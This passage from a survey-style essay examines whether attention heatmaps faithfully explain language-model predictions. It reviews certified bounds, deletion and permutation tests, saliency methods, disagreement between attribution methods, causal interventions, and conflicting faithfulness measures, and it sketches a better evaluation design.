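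*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) verifies stability without training for it. The method computes a lower and an upper bound for each attention weight over all inputs within a given distance of the original, then checks whether the most heavily weighted tokens could change. For example, three weights might have ranges of 0.45 to 0.70, 0.10 to 0.47, and 0.15 to 0.30. The first two ranges overlap, but the weights must sum to one. Since the first weight is at least 0.45 and the third is at least 0.15, the second can be at most 0.40, so the first token always has the largest weight. One of the reported checks used a model with only 16 dimensions.

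*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains a language model's attention to stay the same when a prompt is reworded to invite flattery. The loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights for the plain prompt and for the reworded one, averaged over heads, positions and selected layers. The method is meant to prevent the model from telling users what they want to hear, not to help people who read attention heatmaps.

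Researchers also still remove attention weights as a check after training. *CVTA* (2026) presents a model for predicting irregular time series and tests it by removing the three most and the three least attended variables in turn. The paper counts the near-zero effect of removing the least attended ones as evidence of faithfulness. But if their weights are small, removing them can hardly change the weighted average, whatever those variables contain.

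*When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (2026) directly tests whether stable attention is faithful, using a fake-speech detector that attends to the 13 layers of a speech model. The detector's attention map was highly reproducible when the data were resampled. The study then removed each layer and compared the loss in performance with the layer's attention weight. The correlation was 0.62 in one of the two detection settings. In the other it was −0.28, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 layers, although that map looked just as stable and sharply defined.

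## What the tests can show about a retrained model

Researchers designed the tests of attention to judge explanations of a single model, but those working on remedies use them to compare an ordinary model with a retrained one. The retrained model can score better even if its heatmap shows no more accurately which words the model relied on.

### Attention can matter and still point to the wrong word

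If shuffling the attention weights changes the output, then the output depends on the weights, but the most heavily weighted word may not have supplied the evidence. In the earlier three-word example, the attention weights were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the logits were uneven (3.0, −0.2, 0.0). If the words were *was a waste*, the first logit could be high because a backward LSTM had moved the evidence from *waste* into the state at *was*. The model would then pass the permutation test, even though the darkest word in its heatmap would be *was*.

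Tutek and Šnajder report how much shuffling harms their models, but they say they still need to find out whether a large weight on a hidden state reflects the importance of the word at that position.

Researchers also disagree about whether a good explanation has to rule out others. Wiegreffe and Pinter hold that alternative explanations are a problem if an explanation has to show how the model gets from input to output, but not if it only has to be plausible.

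Tutek and Šnajder reply that fragile predictions leave fewer alternative explanations. This is reasonable under the stricter definition, though they note that one can always create more alternatives by moving weight within the same set of words. But an explanation with few alternatives can still be wrong. In the example, any weights that keep the output within 0.01 of the original must leave at least 0.65 of the attention on *was*, which is the wrong word.

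### Training on the test

Several methods train the model on the same quantity used to evaluate it, or use that quantity to choose settings. Moradi and colleagues used the same three alterations of attention in their training loss and their faithfulness score, and Chrysostomou and Aletras used a deletion measure to choose the strength of their salience penalty.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide a prediction among the inputs, describes an extreme case in which some methods pass a faithfulness test trivially. The test checks whether the input scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on a baseline, and these methods guarantee this by construction.

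*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that directly optimises insertion and deletion curves, which show how the output changes as an evaluator adds or removes features in order of importance. The evaluation also uses these curves, compares two ways of perturbing the images, and separately measures robustness to noise and the response to randomised layers.

It is reasonable to train on a test that captures what a developer wants from attention, and the retrained translation models do depend more on their attention. But a model can also do well on a loss without gaining the property the loss was meant to produce. Moradi's loss rewards any heavily weighted state that affects the output, wherever the state's evidence came from, so the model that attends to *was* would do well. Evaluating on new sentences guards against memorised examples, but revealing a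 flaw in the test itself takes a different kind of test.

The same caution applies when the loss acts on the explanation. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, 2026) argues that training a heatmap to overlap more with a lesion in a medical image can improve where the heatmap points, but this does not show that the classifier relies more on the lesion. Developers can even train attention to hide a model's reliance on particular words, so a better-looking heatmap is not evidence that the model's reasoning has improved.

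### Erased states and unfamiliar texts

Erasing the hidden state at *waste* leaves the word's contributions to other states in place, so testing a claim about words requires deleting the word itself. But the encoder then processes a different text, which may be ungrammatical. "A dull waste of an evening", for example, becomes "A dull of an evening". Bastings and Filippova warn that a fall in probability may come from the odd input rather than the loss of an important word.

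Retraining, like task-scaling, may make decisions easier to flip no matter which words are deleted. Suppose an ordinary model changes its decision after losing 60 per cent of the input words in random order, or 50 per cent in order of attention. A retrained model changes its decision after losing 30 per cent at random or 25 per cent by attention. In both models, deleting by attention takes only a sixth fewer deletions than deleting at random, even though the retrained model's attention score looks twice as good.

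*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argues that altered inputs should resemble the training data. One could replace a word with a natural alternative instead of deleting it, but the new word may also influence the output. If a language model replaces *waste* with *bore*, the sentence is fluent and still negative, so the output may hardly change even if *waste* was decisive. Averaging over many replacements reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

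Another approach is to remove the highlighted words from the training data and train a new model on the shortened texts. The new model has then seen such texts in training, but the result describes that model and not the original. The same is true of FRESH.

A test's result also depends on how much text it removes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that perturbation measures may unfairly penalise explanation methods that lose different amounts of information, and proposes a correction for the expected loss. If a test removes part of each word in proportion to its score, it removes less for a method that gives one high score than for a method that gives several. Sparse attention and ordinary attention could differ in this way even if both rank the words equally well.

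### Saliency methods as the alternative

Bastings and Filippova's main argument is that if researchers judge attention by gradients, they could simply use gradients. They observe that the goal in most papers is to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user is a developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility. Saliency methods are designed to find those words and typically cover the whole path from the word embeddings to the output.

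Convenience is also a weak reason to use attention as an explanation, because computing a gradient takes only one extra backward pass and about one line of code. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that saliency methods give better word alignments than attention does, even in translation, where attention heatmaps began.

Bibal and colleagues reply that models learn attention anyway to improve performance, so getting explanations from it without another tool would be useful. This argument is weak when the other tool takes so little extra work. They add that the debate has led to work on better explanations, but that does not show that attention is the better choice.

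A stronger reply is that a developer can design a model to be readable. In a classifier with a linear output and no mixing between words, the products $\alpha_t z_t$ add up exactly to the logit, and each $z_t$ depends on a single word. A saliency method can only approximate or reproduce this decomposition. With a recurrent encoder, tying and similar methods only reduce the mixing, so a developer still has to measure how much remains.

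Saliency methods have the advantage of working on a model already in use. Someone auditing a deployed classifier learns little about it from the heatmaps of a retrained replacement. A developer can also combine the two approaches by retraining a model and then applying a saliency method to it.

However, the advice to use gradients doesn't specify what to measure. Bastings and Filippova distinguish sensitivity, which is how much a change in the input would change the output, from saliency, which is how much the actual input contributed. Suppose a model's score is $5a + b$, with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 2$. The gradients are 5 and 1, so $a$ ranks first. Gradient × input gives 0.5 and 2, so $b$ ranks first. Both rankings are correct, the first for sensitivity and the second for saliency.

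Bastings and Filippova also accept that some saliency methods are unreliable and that a list of word scores can explain a deep network only in a very narrow sense.

### Explanation methods disagree with one another

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) tested whether agreement between explanation methods can measure how good an explanation is. They trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT on two sentiment datasets and three datasets of sentence pairs. On 500 test inputs from each dataset, they compared LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, two methods based on Shapley values, and attention with one another. For attention, they used the raw weights in the BiLSTM and attention rollout in DistilBERT. The table shows the mean Kendall's $\tau$, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own Shapley variant.

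| Comparison | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Established methods with one another | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention with the established methods | 0.18 | 0.17 |

Across both models, the established methods had a mean correlation of only 0.27 with one another. How well two methods agreed could also vary greatly with the model. On the sentiment sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a correlation of 0.87 for the BiLSTM but 0.05 for DistilBERT.

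Neely and colleagues conclude that rank correlation can measure quality only if one of the rankings is known to be right. A ranking describes a small part of a model's behaviour, so several rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words in a sentence pair contradict each other, there may be no fact about which of them is more important.

The correlations therefore do not establish that attention became more faithful under the conicity penalty and adversarial training, where they were higher, or less faithful under sparse attention, where they were lower. Retraining also makes the results harder to interpret because it changes both the gradients and the attention weights. If the two agree more afterwards, either may have moved towards the other.

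Correlation can still give a useful warning. On the BiLSTM's two sentiment datasets, LIME, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had correlations of 0.47 to 0.87 with one another, while attention's correlations with them were between 0.11 and 0.25. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT are related, but LIME works quite differently, so shared assumptions are unlikely to explain all of their agreement. Attention's lower correlations on these datasets therefore need an explanation. With DistilBERT, attention agreed with the other methods slightly better than they agreed with one another, so a low correlation there is no reason to single out attention.

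### Whether attention can be a cause

*Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) makes a philosophical objection that would apply to any remedy. It uses James Woodward's interventionist account of causal explanation, in which researchers show that a factor causes an outcome by changing the factor and observing what happens to the outcome. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that the other relevant variables stay fixed.

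They argue that changes to attention cannot meet this condition, because attention is only one part of a large system of interdependent variables. They conclude that attention weights cannot provide causal explanations. They recommend looking for other kinds of explanation, such as mathematical explanations, or minimal-model explanations, which show why many differences between systems are irrelevant to the behaviour being explained.

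The conclusion is too strong for the classifier used in most of the experiments. A program can store the hidden states, replace the attention weights and run the output layer, with nothing else changed. This surgical intervention on the weights shows how the output depends on them given those states, but not how the output depends on a word, because each word affects both the states and the weights. Grimsley and colleagues are right that a causal claim about words must account for the rest of the network.

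They also see support for their view in Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint that Jain and Wallace detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them. But a surgical intervention detaches a variable from its usual causes on purpose. Wiegreffe and Pinter prefer to train a complete new model, which changes many variables at once and so is much less surgical.

A more constructive response is to intervene on several components in turn. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes causal abstraction, which systematically varies a model's components to build a causal account of its behaviour. Its basic operation, the interchange intervention, gives a component the value it has when the model processes a different input. Activation patching, which Draye and colleagues used to find circuits, works the same way.

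For attention, one could compare *was a waste* with *was a delight*. Suppose the last word gets 0.8 of the attention in the first text and 0.7 in the second, its logit for the positive class is −2.0 in the first and 2.0 in the second, and the other words' logits are zero. The outputs are then −1.6 and 1.4. Giving the first text the second text's attention weights changes its output only to −1.4, while giving it the second text's hidden states changes its output to 1.6. Nearly all of the difference between the texts therefore comes from the hidden states. Attention shows which words the model used as evidence but not which class they support.

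The objection matters more in practice for a deep Transformer. Changing an attention weight in an early layer alters the vectors and attention weights in later layers, so an experimenter must hold the other routes fixed to isolate one.

### Tasks that do not need attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention cannot be an explanation if the task does not need it. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues extended this argument beyond tasks that involve a single text in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019). They compared recurrent models that learned their attention with models that used equal weights in both training and testing. They also imposed equal weights on trained models at test time. The table gives accuracy in per cent, or BLEU for translation, followed by the change in points.

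| Task | Learned attention | Equal weights in training and testing | Equal weights in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment sentences | 83.4 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| IMDB | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 |
| CNN questions | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 |
| Translation (Multi30k) | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 |

Vashishth and colleagues argue that attention over a single text is only a gate, which scales each hidden state by a number computed from that same text. In tasks with two texts, the weights also depend on the other text. They conclude that attention reflects the model's reasoning in two-text tasks but not in single-text tasks.

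Their human evaluation illustrates the difference. When they shuffled the attention weights, judges found the most heavily weighted words meaningful in only 12 per cent of the film reviews, yet the model still classified 84 per cent correctly. On the bAbI questions, shuffling left only 24 per cent of the answers correct.

A gate determines how much of each state reaches the output, so it can carry information about what a model relied on. The gate argument therefore does not support such a sharp division. The IMDB figures also show that a trained model can use attention for a task that does not need it. Training a model with equal attention weights lowers the score by 0.8 points, but imposing equal weights on a model that has learned attention lowers it by 6.3. The larger figure is the relevant one because an explanation concerns the trained model.

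The SNLI result exaggerates the contrast between tasks. With equal weights throughout, accuracy falls to 33.9 per cent, almost exactly chance for three classes. As Vashishth and colleagues describe the model, its output layer receives only a weighted average of states from the first sentence, so the second sentence can affect the prediction only through the attention weights, and equal weights remove that effect. Neely and colleagues used a BiLSTM whose output layer receives vectors from both sentences, and equal weights lowered its SNLI accuracy only from 80.7 to 80.4 per cent. How much attention matters therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

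The main evidence for most of the remedies comes from single-text classification, although the conicity penalty and adversarial training were also tried on sentence pairs and questions, and Moradi's objective on translation. Single-text experiments are still useful, because a remedy may make attention matter where it previously did not, as tying did on IMDB. But success on single-text classification does not show that a method would work when a model has to compare two texts.

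### Measures of faithfulness can conflict

Even on a suitable task, two measures can rank explanations of the same prediction differently. Suppose a classifier gives "never dull, superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and two explanations each highlight one word.

| Highlighted word | Probability with that word alone | Probability without that word | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
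|---|---|---|---|---|
| *superb* | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| *never* | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Sufficiency favours *superb*, which supports the prediction by itself. Comprehensiveness favours *never*, because without it *dull* counts against the film.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that such reversals can occur between any two of three measures: sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity. Infidelity treats an explanation's scores as predictions of how the output will change:

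$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\boldsymbol\phi\cdot I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $\boldsymbol\phi$ contains the scores, $I$ is a random change to the input $x$, and $s$ is the model's score for its original prediction. Attention weights suit this measure poorly because they are never negative and so cannot predict that removing a word such as *dull* would raise the score.

Shanklin and colleagues trace the conflicts to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The general definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open, so they argue that evaluators should justify them by what the explanation is for. Their example is the notice in which a US lender must give the principal reasons for refusing credit.

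Comprehensiveness is more useful than sufficiency when a heatmap is used to check whether a model relies on a forbidden word, because a set of words can be sufficient for the prediction without including the forbidden word. A claim that a remedy made attention "more faithful" is therefore incomplete unless the measure and the use are specified.

### A more convincing test

A convincing evaluation would first define what the heatmap is supposed to show, such as which words a prediction depends on. It would then include at least one kind of test that was not used in the training loss or in choosing settings.

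Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic with frozen weights is a good candidate for testing a retrained model. The small network processes each word separately, so a large weight on *was* would not help it if the evidence came from *waste*. However, the network can score well whenever the weights favor useful words, including words that annotators marked but the model ignored. The diagnostic therefore needs to be combined with deleting or replacing words in the original model's input.

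The evaluation would also include cases where the experimenter knows which words the model uses. Neely and colleagues point to datasets built so that the correct ranking of features is known. Human rationales cannot show which words the model uses, because they record what people consider relevant.

For text, an experimenter could insert one invented word into positive training reviews and another into negative ones. If a test review contains an invented word that contradicts the rest of the text, a model that predicts the sentiment paired with that word must be relying on it, so attention should rank the word first. The experimenter would have to check separately that the ordinary and the retrained model each rely on the word, because retraining may change which evidence a model uses.

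Inserting a third invented word at random into reviews of both classes would show whether attention also highlights words that carry no information. Bai and colleagues, as described by Bibal and colleagues, argue that attention can give such words high importance. Some of the planted cues should require the model to combine two distant words, since a single obvious cue is much easier to find than the evidence in most real texts.

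Both models would need the same amount of training and several random starting points. The comparison should include a network without context and a random deletion order for each model. It should also apply the same saliency method to both models, which would show whether reading the retrained model's attention is any better than computing its gradients.

The results should include the share of individual heatmaps that fail as well as the average score. Tutek and Šnajder cite two views of how many failures are acceptable. Cynthia Rudin holds that if even a small fraction of a model's explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the rest. Zachary Lipton says people may still trust a model that makes mistakes if humans would also make mistakes on the same inputs.
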